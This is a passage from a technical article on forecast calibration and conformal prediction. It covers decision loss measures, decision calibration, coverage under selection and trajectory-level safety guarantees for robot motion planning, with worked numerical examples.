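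A commuter can use calibrated forecasts without knowing how the forecaster produces them or telling the forecaster what she wants. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that she can treat the forecasts as if they were correct, because no other way of turning them into actions gives a higher payoff.

### What calibration leaves out

Zero swap regret means nobody can do better by acting differently on the same forecasts. Better forecasts might still help a lot. If it rains on 30% of days and the base-rate forecaster says 30% every day, the neighbour never carries an umbrella and is right on 70% of days. Another forecaster says 10% on three quarters of days and 90% on the rest. If these forecasts are calibrated too, the neighbour has zero swap regret with either forecaster, but he is right on 90% of days with the second.

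A forecaster can also stay calibrated while choosing what to reveal. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% on half of days and 60% on the others, and the forecaster sells umbrellas. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, a neighbour carries an umbrella half the time and is right on 60% of days. If the forecaster says 50% every day instead, the forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, but the neighbour always carries an umbrella and is right on only 50% of days.

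In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study what such a forecaster can do when a small amount of calibration error is allowed and people take the forecasts at face value. If the forecaster's payoff depends only on the forecast and the action it leads to, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in the middle accurately.

### Small errors that ruin decisions

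No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and how much harm a small error can do depends heavily on how one measures the error. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) give an extreme example in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. It rains on half of days, and the forecaster says 0.5−ε when it will rain and 0.5+ε when it won't. Moving every forecast by ε would give a constant 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, but the neighbour, whose threshold for acting is 0.5, is wrong every day under the original forecasts.

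Here are four measures of the error when ε = 0.01, so that the forecasts are 0.49 and 0.51:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to calibration | Average distance from the forecasts to the nearest calibrated ones | At most 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | Largest value of E[(Y − p) · w(p)], for weights w between −1 and 1 that change no faster than p does | 0.0051 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average of \|p − q(p)\| | 0.51 |
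| Calibration decision loss (CDL) | Largest swap regret in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1 | 1 |

The smooth error is tiny because the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so the two large errors, which have opposite signs, nearly cancel. ECE takes each forecast value separately, so nothing cancels. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) introduced CDL, which is as high as it can be here because swapping the neighbour's two actions would take him from always wrong to always right. All four measures are zero at ε = 0, so ECE and CDL jump as soon as ε is positive, just as the neighbour's decisions do.

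A weaker standard is external regret, the gain from switching to one fixed action for all days. The neighbour's external regret is 0.5, since always carrying an umbrella would make him right half the time. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes U-calibration, a measure that bounds external regret for everyone who acts on the forecasts.

ECE and CDL are closely related:

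ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

The upper bound holds because believing p when the truth is q changes the expected utility of any action by at most |p − q|, so the best response to p can fall short of the best response to q by at most 2|p − q|. The lower bound comes from the squared-error problem in the proof above, where swap regret is the average of (p − q)², which is at least ECE². Hartline and colleagues state the upper bound without the factor of 2, but their own example shows that the factor is necessary, since CDL is 1 and ECE is only 0.51. If ECE is 0.05, nobody loses more than a tenth of their utility range to miscalibration.

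Hartline and colleagues add random noise to forecasts that are close to calibrated but dangerous to act on. Suppose the noise is uniform and at most 0.1 in either direction. A forecast of 0.49 then lands between 0.39 and 0.59, and a forecast of 0.51 between 0.41 and 0.61. About 90% of the noisy forecasts fall where these ranges overlap, and among those it rains exactly half the time. ECE drops from 0.51 to about 0.10, and the neighbour is right on 45% of days instead of none.

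If the distance to calibration is ε, adding suitable noise to the forecasts reduces both ECE and CDL to the order of √ε. No method that adjusts each forecast separately can guarantee a better order. The researchers use noise from differential privacy, a technique for hiding individual records in data, because it makes nearby forecasts almost impossible to tell apart.

The noise makes the forecasts safer to trust, but it also destroys information. Before it was added, anyone who noticed the pattern in the forecasts could have been right every day by doing the opposite of what they suggested. Minimizing CDL directly also gives a better guarantee than post-processing a forecaster built to have a small distance to calibration. Over T rounds against an adversary, known algorithms for the direct approach achieve an error of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, while post-processing cannot guarantee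 better than order 1/T^(1/3).

### Measuring calibration from a sample

CDL is the right quantity for a decision maker to worry about, but nobody can reliably estimate it from data. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and are perfectly calibrated, so the true CDL is zero. In a finite sample, no two forecasts are equal, so each forecast value appears once, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. In the squared-error problem, the measured regret compared with replacing every forecast with its actual outcome is therefore at least 1/9, even with a million cases.

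Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both bound the swap regret of exact best response in every decision problem and shrink to zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows. Earlier work avoided this problem by considering only replacements that preserve the order of the forecasts, which leads to the cutoff calibration error, the largest total bias over any interval of forecasts. This restriction excludes the neighbour's best replacement in the 0.49 and 0.51 example, because it reverses the order.

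Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask people to round the forecast before acting on it, which is entirely within their control. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. Choose a number m and randomly round each forecast to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with odds that keep its average unchanged.
2. Let π_j be the share of forecasts that land on j/m and q_j the frequency of the event among them. Writing (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0, compute

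   SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j≤i} π_j (q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j>i} π_j (i/m − q_j)₊ ].

3. Do this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. SCDL is the smallest value of max(SCDL_m, 1/m).

The index i stands for a decision maker's threshold for acting. The first sum covers cases where the forecast is below the threshold but the true frequency is above it, and the second covers the reverse. A small m gives many cases per rounded value but makes the forecasts coarse, and the last step balances these two effects.

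If SCDL equals α and utilities lie between 0 and 1, anyone who rounds the forecasts this way and then best-responds has a swap regret of at most 4α in any decision problem. In the 0.49 and 0.51 example, m is 16 and SCDL is 0.075. After rounding to sixteenths, the neighbour sees exactly 0.5 on 84% of days and is right on 42% of days overall. His swap regret is 0.16, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.30.

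With T cases, the estimate of SCDL has an expected error of order T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, and no measure with this kind of guarantee can improve on T^(−1/2). The best earlier option, a version of ECE that groups forecasts into bins, achieves T^(−1/3). Taking the cutoff error to a power of at most 2/3, which it needs for a full guarantee, gives no better rate than that. (ChatGPT Pro discovered the 2/3 limit and its proof, which the researchers checked.)

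The improvement may take a lot of data to show up. For a calibrated forecaster, the new bound is of order T^(−1/2) log T. With the unknown constants set to 1, the bound is 0.014 at a million cases, which is higher than the 0.010 for the binned error.

The researchers also ran simulations with 1,000 cases each. SCDL had the smallest standard deviation of four measures in three of the four settings. But its values were often smaller too, and relative to the size of those values, its standard deviation was the smallest in only one setting.

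### Calibrating for known decisions

Full calibration is impractical when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a model gives probabilities for ten diseases, each rounded to the nearest 10%. There are 92,378 possible forecasts, and full calibration requires that, among the patients who get each forecast, every disease occurs as often as predicted. A doctor choosing among four treatments needs to check only 40 averages, because it is enough that, among the patients she gives each treatment, the average forecast for each disease matches how common it is.

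This property is called decision calibration. Let f(X) be the list of forecast probabilities, let Y be a list with a 1 for the disease the patient has and 0 for the others, and let b be the doctor's best-response rule. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for her if, for every action a,

E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{b(f(X)) = a}] = 0,

where the factor 1{…} is 1 if she takes action a and 0 otherwise. They are ε-decision-calibrated if every entry of this average is within ε of zero. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, show that her swap regret is then at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how quickly utility changes with the outcome.

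To see why, suppose she replaces antibiotics with quarantine in every case where she chose antibiotics. Over those cases, each treatment's contribution to her expected utility differs from the value computed from the forecasts by at most Lε. She chose antibiotics because their computed value was at least as high as quarantine's, so the replacement gains at most 2Lε. Adding this up over all her actions gives the bound.

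*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration and showed that the number of cases it requires grows polynomially with the number of classes, while full calibration can require exponentially many. Its definition required only that the forecast loss of the chosen action match the actual loss. Lu, Roth and Shi point out in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) that this is too weak for swap regret. A doctor also needs accurate estimates for the treatments she rejected, which the version above (Noarov and colleagues, 2023) provides.

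Even this version is weaker than full calibration. Hu and Wu give an example of a forecaster who says 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. Suppose each forecast appears on half the days. The commuter, whose threshold is 0.3, carries her umbrella every day. The average forecast and the average frequency on those days are both 0.5, so the forecasts are decision-calibrated for her and her swap regret is zero. But if she learned to read 0.4 as 0.2, she would leave the umbrella at home on half the days and save an average of 0.05 units a day. Her neighbour, whose threshold is 0.5, makes the best choice given the true frequencies every day, even though the forecasts are not decision-calibrated for him.

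Needing less data also doesn't make every calculation easy. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, note that measuring decision calibration against all possible losses takes time exponential in the number of classes, even for people choosing between just two actions. If the doctor's utilities are known, only the 40 averages need to be checked.

Hegazy and colleagues propose utility calibration as a less demanding test. For cases where a user's predicted utility falls in a given interval, it compares the prediction with the utility the user actually gets. A low error means that users can tell when to expect a poor result, but it does not ensure that they chose the best action.

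### One forecast for many users

A weather service has thousands of users with different thresholds for acting and can't retrain its model for each of them. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that can serve many such users. It is defined relative to a set of loss functions and a set of benchmark policies that map the available information to actions. For every loss in the set, acting on the omnipredictor's forecasts must do at least as well on average as the best benchmark policy for that loss, up to a small error ε.

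This requirement can rule out the forecaster who says 30% every day. Suppose one benchmark policy is to carry an umbrella whenever the barometer falls, and it rains on 80% of those days. The neighbour would do better to follow the barometer than the forecast. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues require that, for each pair of actions, forecasts be unbiased across the cases where the user's best response is the first action and the benchmark policy picks the second. A constant 30% forecast fails because it is 50 percentage points too low on days when the barometer falls.

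Together with decision calibration, this condition protects users against even stronger alternatives. For example, the neighbour could not gain by using one benchmark policy on the days he carried an umbrella and another on the days he didn't. These results are easiest to get when utility is linear in the outcome. For general nonlinear losses, which can represent risk aversion, the sample size in Lu and colleagues' bounds grows exponentially with the dimension of the outcome, but only polynomially for one family of utility functions that economists often use.

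Many users also have constraints that build up over time, such as a minimum number of hours that a factory must run. In *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025), each user drops any action that has ever violated one of their constraints and best-responds with the remaining actions. Each action can therefore cause at most one violation, so the total is at most the number of actions, however many rounds there are. Total regret over T rounds grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, so average regret per round shrinks to zero. This regret is measured against actions that satisfy the constraints in every round, and there may be few of them. The forecaster must also know every user's utilities and constraints.

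### Does it improve real decisions?

Most of the support for acting on calibrated probabilities is theoretical. The equivalence with zero swap regret, the regret bounds and the sampling rates are proved, but the proofs don't establish how much utility a real user gains when someone recalibrates a real model. There are fewer empirical results, and the measured gains are modest.

Zhao and colleagues compared decision calibration with ordinary recalibration on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Decision calibration narrowed the gap between the loss users expected and their actual loss, but reduced the actual loss only slightly. This is less surprising given the neighbour's case above, where badly miscalibrated forecasts still led to the right action every day. With corrected forecasts, he would know how often to expect rain, but he would make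 the same choices.

Knowing a decision rule's expected loss is useful in its own right, for example when deciding whether to deploy a system at all. But Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* that forecasts with ordinary calibration, which holds only on average, can still give inaccurate predictions of that loss.

Bairaktari and colleagues tested how well different calibration measures track the regret of a simulated user with a threshold of 0.35. With an ordinary logistic-regression forecaster, ECE, the cutoff error and SCDL all correlated strongly with regret. When the researchers replaced each forecast p with 1−p, the cutoff error stopped tracking regret. SCDL still correlated moderately with regret, but the older binned ECE correlated more strongly. The test was somewhat unfair to SCDL, because its guarantee applies to users who round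 the forecasts and the simulated user did not.

The most common fix for miscalibration in practice is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose T to fit held-out data. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that temperature scaling never changes which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. Someone who always acts on the most likely class therefore gets the same utility as before, and only people who use other thresholds can gain.

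Users can also make worse decisions when one temperature covers different kinds of data. The models in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* share a temperature among all sources with the same type of question. A shared temperature cannot correct both overconfidence on one source and underconfidence on another. Suppose a model assigns 80% to cases from two equally common sources, and the event happens in 60% of cases from the first and all cases from the second. The pooled frequency is 80%, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated and the best temperature leaves them unchanged. But a user who should act only above 70% will act on every case from the first source, when they should act on none.

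## Acting only on selected predictions

The argument that the dispatcher's promise was safe assumed that nobody had singled out the delivery. But people often make predictions for many cases and act on only a few. A chemist scores thousands of compounds and tests the most promising ones, and a hospital may pay less attention to patients whose forecasts look reassuring. Selection also happens when someone picks a whole policy by its estimated value, or when an automated judge answers only if it is confident. Under a 90% guarantee, one prediction in ten can be wrong, and those errors may be concentrated among the selected cases.

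### Ten equal options

Suppose a firm is choosing among ten suppliers. Each would save it exactly $100,000 a year, but the firm doesn't know this. For each supplier, an analyst gives a lower bound on the savings that has a 90% chance of being no higher than the true figure. The errors are independent, and the firm picks the supplier with the highest bound.

If any of the ten bounds is above $100,000, the highest one is. The chosen supplier's bound is therefore right only if all ten are right, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, nine bounds in ten are right, as the analyst promised, but the firm relies on a wrong one about 65% of the time.

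This is the winner's curse, where the option that looks best tends to be overestimated. All ten suppliers are equal, so the firm loses nothing by choosing this one. But it will probably save less than the bound, which matters if switching suppliers costs $110,000.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ widely. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated noisy estimates of many candidates' values and computed an ordinary 90% interval for the candidate with the highest estimate. With strong differences between candidates, the interval contained the winner's true value 88.8% of the time, because the best candidate nearly always won. With medium differences the figure was 77.9%, and with none it was 0.85%. From the supplier calculation, we would expect a figure this low. A two-sided 90% interval lies entirely above the true value 5%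 of the time, so with 100 equal candidates the winner's interval would contain the true value about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the time.

The curse arises when each option has its own bound and each bound has its own chance of error. A doctor avoids it by comparing treatments using one prediction set for the patient's illness.

### Coverage among the selected cases

Selecting cases can undermine a guarantee as much as selecting options can. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data in which the allowed miss rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong.

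Those two figures are compatible. Suppose a chemist screens 10,000 compounds and 300 of them get the set {active}. A 1% miss rate allows 100 misses, and if all of them fall among those 300, a third of the 300 are inactive. The other 9,700 sets are all correct, but the chemist doesn't act on them.

What the chemist needs is selection-conditional coverage, which is coverage among only those cases that a selection rule picked out:

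P(the set contains the true outcome | the rule selects the case) ≥ 1−α.

An older standard, the false coverage rate, is the expected fraction of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the true outcome, counting the fraction as zero when no case is selected. It can be a much weaker standard than selection-conditional coverage. Suppose a doctor sees one patient and has a 5% chance of acting on the prediction, and the set misses whenever she acts. The false coverage rate is 5%, which meets a 10% target, but selection-conditional coverage is zero.

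Unlike 90% coverage for every individual input, selection-conditional coverage is achievable without strong assumptions about the data.

### Calibrating on cases the rule would have selected

Ordinary calibration compares a selected case with all the past cases, including many that the rule would never have picked. Jin and Ren's method, Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference (JOMI), compares it only with past cases that would have been selected in its place. For each selected case, the method works as follows:

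1. Pick a candidate outcome y for the selected case, and a calibration case i.
2. Swap the two. Case i takes the selected case's place among the new cases, and the selected case joins the calibration data with outcome y.
3. Run the selection rule again. If it selects case i in its new position, put i in the reference set.
4. Repeat this for every calibration case, and compute the usual conformal threshold from the scores in the reference set alone.
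5. Keep y in the prediction set if its score is at most that threshold, then move on to the next candidate outcome.

Suppose the courier firm has 999 calibration deliveries and 200 new ones, and the dispatcher offers a money-back promise on the 20 new deliveries with the shortest forecasts. The 21st shortest forecast is 25 minutes. The reference set is the calibration deliveries with forecasts under 25 minutes, because those would have ranked among the 20. If there are 99 of them, the threshold is the 90th smallest of their scores. Suppose very short forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so this threshold is 18 minutes instead of the 12 that the firm would use for deliveries in general. A forecast of 20 minutes then gets an interval from 2 to 38 minutes instead of 8 to 32.

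The method works because swapping the selected delivery with any of its 99 reference cases leads to the same selection. The dispatcher's choice therefore gives no information about how the delivery's score ranks among the 100, so the ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction still applies. The proof requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable given the inputs of the other new cases, and that the selection rule not depend on the order of the calibration cases.

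The method works with many selection rules. Jin and Ren give efficient versions for selecting the top K cases, or every case above a cutoff based on past data. The method also handles rules that maximize total predicted value within a budget, and rules that limit the expected share of false discoveries among the selected cases. The rule can also depend on a first round of conformal sets, for example by selecting the patients with the narrowest intervals. If a rule uses the calibration outcomes, the reference set can change with the candidate y, but the false-discovery rule requires only two reference sets.

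Selection rules that depend on the order of the cases need other methods. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) uses a permutation test for such rules when cases arrive one at a time.

The main drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. If the firm had only its original 99 calibration deliveries and a tenth of them qualified, the reference set would contain about ten cases, barely enough for a finite interval at α = 0.1. A computer must also be able to rerun the selection rule on swapped data, so a dispatcher who goes by instinct can't use the method.

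### Drug candidates and hospital stays

Jin and Ren tested JOMI on 41,127 compounds from an HIV screen. They trained a small neural network on 20% of the data to predict whether a compound binds to its target, then repeatedly split the rest into calibration and test halves. With one common score, ordinary conformal sets missed too often among the compounds with the lowest predictions and less often than allowed among those with the highest. With a simpler score, this pattern reversed, so a user can't assume that selection always pushes coverage in the same direction. JOMI met its coverage target with both scores.

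In a second task, the researchers predicted how strongly a drug binds to a target and chose drugs to maximize predicted benefit within a budget, using simulated development costs. Among the chosen drugs, ordinary intervals missed the true binding strength far too often. JOMI restored the promised coverage, but its intervals were longer.

The health data covered intensive care stays, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. One rule selected patients whose first interval for the length of stay was at most five days wide. This imitates a common safety scheme in which people review only the uncertain cases. Among the selected patients, who would go unreviewed, ordinary intervals missed the true length of stay too often, while JOMI reached its target by widening the intervals. At small α, ordinary intervals also missed too often for patients whose interval ended before day six.

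These are good tests of the selection problem, but random splits make the calibration and test cases exchangeable by design. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients has no guarantee that its new patients are exchangeable with them.

### Making every bound hold at once

Another fix is to make all the bounds hold at once with high probability. Giving each of the ten suppliers a 99% bound does this, just as 99% coverage did for the ten treatments. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works even if the errors are dependent. The firm can then choose a supplier by any method, including instinct, and that supplier's bound will hold at least 90% of the time.

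Splitting the error budget this way requires a lot of calibration data when there are hundreds of bounds. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (Bray and Cheng, 2026) studies robots built from wheeled modules that can split into smaller robots or merge into larger ones. A module's weak wheel may go unnoticed while healthy neighbours pull it along, but the module may then be unable to do a job alone. After a 12-second test drive, the robot predicts how well each possible configuration could move in ten directions. With about 20 configurations on average, one test drive produces roughly 200 bounds. A separate conformal bound for each, with a miss rate of 0.1/200, would require at least 1,999 calibration cases.

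Bray and Cheng instead calibrate a single margin on each episode's worst error, where an episode is one test drive and all the decisions based on it. Let ρ̂ be the predicted capability of a configuration in one direction, ρ its true capability and σ the spread of the prediction. The score of a calibration episode is

r = max over all configurations and directions of (ρ̂ − ρ)/σ.

With 100 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, the margin q is the 91st smallest score, and each lower bound is ρ̂ − qσ. If a new episode's worst error is at most q, every bound in that episode holds. When whole episodes are exchangeable, this happens with probability at least 90%, so the robot can choose whichever configuration looks best without losing the guarantee.

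In simulation, only 0.95% of 1,050 test episodes contained an unsafe commitment (certifying a configuration for a job it could not do), against a limit of 10%. The robot still certified 95.3% of the capable choices among the hard cases, so it was not refusing everything. At least one bound was too high in 12.5% of episodes, slightly over the 10% target. Most of these errors changed no decision, and with only 100 calibration episodes, a gap of that size is within the usual variation between calibration samples.

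A second simulation compared the same physics model with and without a calibrated margin. When the real motors behaved as the model assumed, the uncalibrated version made unsafe commitments in 0.61% of episodes. When the motors departed most from the model, this rose to 34.5%, against 1.2% with the margin. The comparison overstates the benefit of calibration, because the calibrated version certified few capable configurations, and a robot that refuses most jobs will rarely make an unsafe commitment. Bray and Cheng disclose that this happened even where the test drive had covered the relevant conditions, and they suspect a construction error.

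Simultaneous bounds also don't guarantee selection-conditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 and others with a true value of 0, and applied the Bonferroni correction to 90% intervals. The winner's interval contained its true value 98.3% of the time overall. It did so every time the best candidate won, but only 81.1% of the time when another candidate won. So someone who picks the wrong option is also more likely to be overconfident about it. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional guarantees, although they concede that these can be so demanding that the intervals are of little use.

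### Choosing the error level afterwards

An analyst can also introduce selection by choosing the coverage level, rather than the cases, after seeing the data. Suppose she computes 95% prediction sets for a yes-or-no diagnosis, finds that most contain both answers, and switches to 80% sets because they look more useful. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, point out that the 80% guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that she fixed the level in advance. A calibration sample with unusually low scores produces small sets, so sets that look useful may contain the correct diagnosis less often than the stated level.

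Their repair is a guarantee for every level at once. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration sample, the sets at every level 1−α have true coverage of at least 1−α. The simplest version replaces the observed fraction of scores below each threshold with that fraction minus

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of calibration cases. The analyst then uses the smallest threshold for which the reduced fraction is still at least 1−α.

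With 999 cases and δ = 0.1, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the 838th smallest score, compared with the 800th in ordinary conformal prediction. If she had fixed the 80% level in advance, about the 816th would have given the same 90% confidence, so the freedom to choose the level later raises the threshold by roughly 22 places. With 99 cases, the correction is 12.3 points, and no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla also give a sharper version that produces smaller sets at high coverage levels.

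The proof requires independent draws from one distribution and a single level that the analyst chooses for everyone. If she chooses each patient's level after seeing that patient's set, she is selecting cases again, and coverage could be well below 80% among the patients for whom she chose the 80% level.

### Choosing the model afterwards

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measure how much coverage falls when an analyst calibrates many models on the same data and keeps the one with the narrowest sets. This is another example of the winner's curse, because the narrowest sets may come from a model that was lucky on the calibration data. In one simulation with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage was 88.3% with two candidate models and 81.5% with 1,600.

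One fix is to choose the model on one half of the calibration data and compute the threshold on the other. This restores the guarantee but leaves less data for each step. Liang and colleagues avoid the split by including the new case when they choose the model. For each possible outcome, they add the new case with that outcome to the calibration data, choose the model with the narrowest prediction sets on all n+1 cases, and keep the outcome if its score under that model is within the threshold. All n+1 cases now affect the choice of model in the same way, so exchangeability again gives 90% coverage.

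When the score is the absolute error, the final set combines intervals around the forecasts of the selected model and of the rejected models that could have been selected if the new case had favoured them. All the intervals have the same width as the selected model's. If these models agree about the new case, the correction barely widens the set, but if they disagree, the set gets wider or splits into pieces.

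The researchers compared these methods on protein data, with 400 models and 500 calibration cases:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest model, no correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Separate data for choice and calibration | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| New case included in the choice | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Lower α to allow for the worst possible loss of coverage | 99.2% | 19.76 |

The last method relies on a general bound that allows for a loss of up to 9.5 percentage points here, but the actual loss was about 2 points. Including the new case in the choice made the sets about 5% wider than with no correction, and splitting the data made them about 6% wider. With 500 calibration cases, splitting is nearly as good and much simpler. The advantage of avoiding a split was larger in some simulations with only 100 cases.

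## Guarantees over many steps

The courier's parcel went straight to the customer, so one interval was enough to judge whether the promise was safe. A robot crossing a busy square must predict each pedestrian's position at every step of its route, and one large error can cause a collision.

Suppose the route has twenty steps and the prediction set at each step has 95% coverage. If the misses are independent, all twenty sets contain the true value with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But the misses may well be dependent, and then the only general tool is the union bound, which caps the chance of at least one miss at the sum of the miss rates. Here that sum is 20 × 5% = 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

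### Calibrating steps and calibrating runs

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A predictor is calibrated at the step level if the prediction set at each step contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α. It is calibrated at the trajectory level if, with probability at least 1−α, every set in a run contains the true outcome. Trajectory-level calibration implies step-level calibration, but the reverse is false.

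For example, suppose five of 100 runs miss at each of twenty steps. If the same five runs miss every time, the other 95 have no misses. But if runs 1 to 5 miss at step 1, runs 6 to 10 at step 2 and so on, every run has exactly one miss. Step-level coverage is 95% in both cases, but trajectory-level coverage is 95% in the first and zero in the second.

The simplest way to get a trajectory-level guarantee is to make each step stricter, as the Bonferroni correction did for the ten suppliers. Coverage of 90% over twenty steps requires 99.5% coverage at each step, and a finite threshold then needs at least 199 calibration cases. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which describes a controller that works from images, splits the risk this way and sets the threshold to infinity when there are too few cases.

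*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that the 36% figure holds as a lower bound, even when misses at different steps aren't independent, if each step has coverage of at least 95% among the runs with no earlier miss. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't provide this stronger guarantee, because its coverage at step seven, for example, averages over all runs, including those with an earlier miss.

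### Scoring the whole run

The standard fix is to treat a whole run as one calibration case and score it by its largest error, as Bray and Cheng did with each episode of their modular robots. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, do this for a robot that has to estimate its state because it can't fully observe it. They compute the usual conformal threshold q from the largest estimation error in each calibration run. With probability at least 1−α, the error in a new run is then at most q at every sampled time.

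At α = 0.1, nine calibration runs are enough for a finite threshold, whereas the union bound requires 199. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the proof requires exchangeability only between whole runs.

The guarantee covers only the sampled times, and a robot can also crash between them. Jahanshahi and Chen assume that the error e grows no faster than L·e + w, for known constants L and w. After a time Δ without a new sample, the error is then at most

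q·e^(LΔ) + (w/L)(e^(LΔ) − 1),

where e in the exponentials is the usual mathematical constant. If q is 0.5 metres, L is 1 per second, w is 0.2 metres per second and the robot samples every tenth of a second, the allowance rises from 50 to about 57 centimetres just before each new sample.

A single threshold for every step can be much too large for the early ones. Forecasts of a pedestrian's position might typically be off by 10 centimetres after one step and 2 metres after twenty. The late errors then determine q, and the robot has to stay far from someone whose next position it can predict accurately. One solution is to divide each error by the typical error for that step, estimated from separate data, before taking the maximum. If the threshold for these scaled errors is 1.5, the allowance is 15 centimetres at the first step and 3 metres at the last. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control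 in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a refinement by Cleaveland and colleagues, who choose the scaling factors by optimization, to get tighter bounds than the union bound gives.

### Planning around people who don't react

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, show how to turn these error bounds into safe motion. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's path, and the calibrated radii form a tube around it. Let x be the robot's position at some step, Ŷ the pedestrian's predicted position and C the tube's radius there. If the robot must stay at least half a metre away, the planner requires

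‖x − Ŷ‖ ≥ 0.5 + C.

If the tube has a radius of 0.8 metres, the robot keeps 1.3 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position. A pedestrian inside the tube is at most 0.8 metres from that position, so the robot stays at least half a metre from them. If the tube contains the pedestrian's whole path with probability 1−α, the robot keeps a safe distance for the whole run with at least that probability. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) enlarges the margins in a similar way when the uncertainty is about the robot's own motion.

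The proof works for any tube with trajectory-level coverage. Lindemann and colleagues built their tube with the union bound rather than the largest-error score, and the tube was very conservative in their first experiment. They simulated three pedestrians over 20 steps and used 2,000 calibration trajectories. The tube contained the full path in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%), compared with a target of 95%.

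A robot that replans at every step can be less cautious. It carries out only the first move of each plan, so the guarantee requires only that the one-step-ahead predictions hold throughout the run. In the same experiment, replanning reduced the average objective value, which penalized high speeds, from 414 to 367.

The theorem for replanning assumes that the planner can always find a path, but new forecasts may block every route. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) addresses this by jointly calibrating all the forecasts made during a run. When they all hold, the pedestrian is inside every region forecast for a given step, so the robot needs to avoid only one of those regions. A path that was acceptable earlier then stays acceptable.

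Lindemann and colleagues ran their second experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians at an intersection. The car broke its safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs, against a limit of 5%. This is encouraging, but the experiment is an imperfect test of the theorem. Each run had 60 steps, but they divided the 5% risk by only 30 because calibration data were scarce, so the union bound for a full run is 10%. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each forecasting distance, and let the planner relax the margin when it otherwise had no path.

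All this assumes that the robot doesn't affect how the pedestrians walk. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently if a robot gets too close, and planning among agents that react needs different methods.

### Reallocating risk during the run

Giving every step an equal share of the risk is wasteful when the robot is near people at only a few of them. *Conformal Prediction in The Loop* (Wang and Ning, 2025) lets the planner move risk between steps and recover what it hasn't used.

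After each step, their method estimates how much risk the robot actually took. It takes the latest forecast of the pedestrian's position, adds each of L held-out forecast errors to it in turn, and counts how many of the resulting positions would have meant a collision. The estimated risk is

β = (1 + number of collisions)/(1 + L).

The remaining steps share α minus the sum of the βs so far. Suppose α is 20% and there are twenty steps, so each starts with a 1% share. If 15 of 8,000 held-out errors would have caused a collision, β is 16/8,001, or 0.2%. After ten such steps, the robot has used 2 of its 20 percentage points, so each of the other ten steps can have a 1.8% risk, which allows a narrower tube. β is usually below the original share because the tube is sized as if every large error would cause a collision, and most would not.

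Setting the past risk to zero because the robot hasn't crashed would break the guarantee. With two steps and a 10% budget, a robot could take a 5% risk, survive, and then take a 10% risk on the second step. Its total risk would be 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.5%.

Wang and Ning also choose the shares of risk with an iterative procedure that plans a path, finds the steps where the safety margin restricts it, moves risk to them from the other steps and plans again. In one simulation, a larger share for step nine narrowed the tubes enough for the vehicle to pass between two obstacles instead of going around them.

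The gains in cost were large, but most of them didn't come from feedback. These are the average costs for a simulated vehicle at α = 0.2, where the cost penalizes steering and acceleration:

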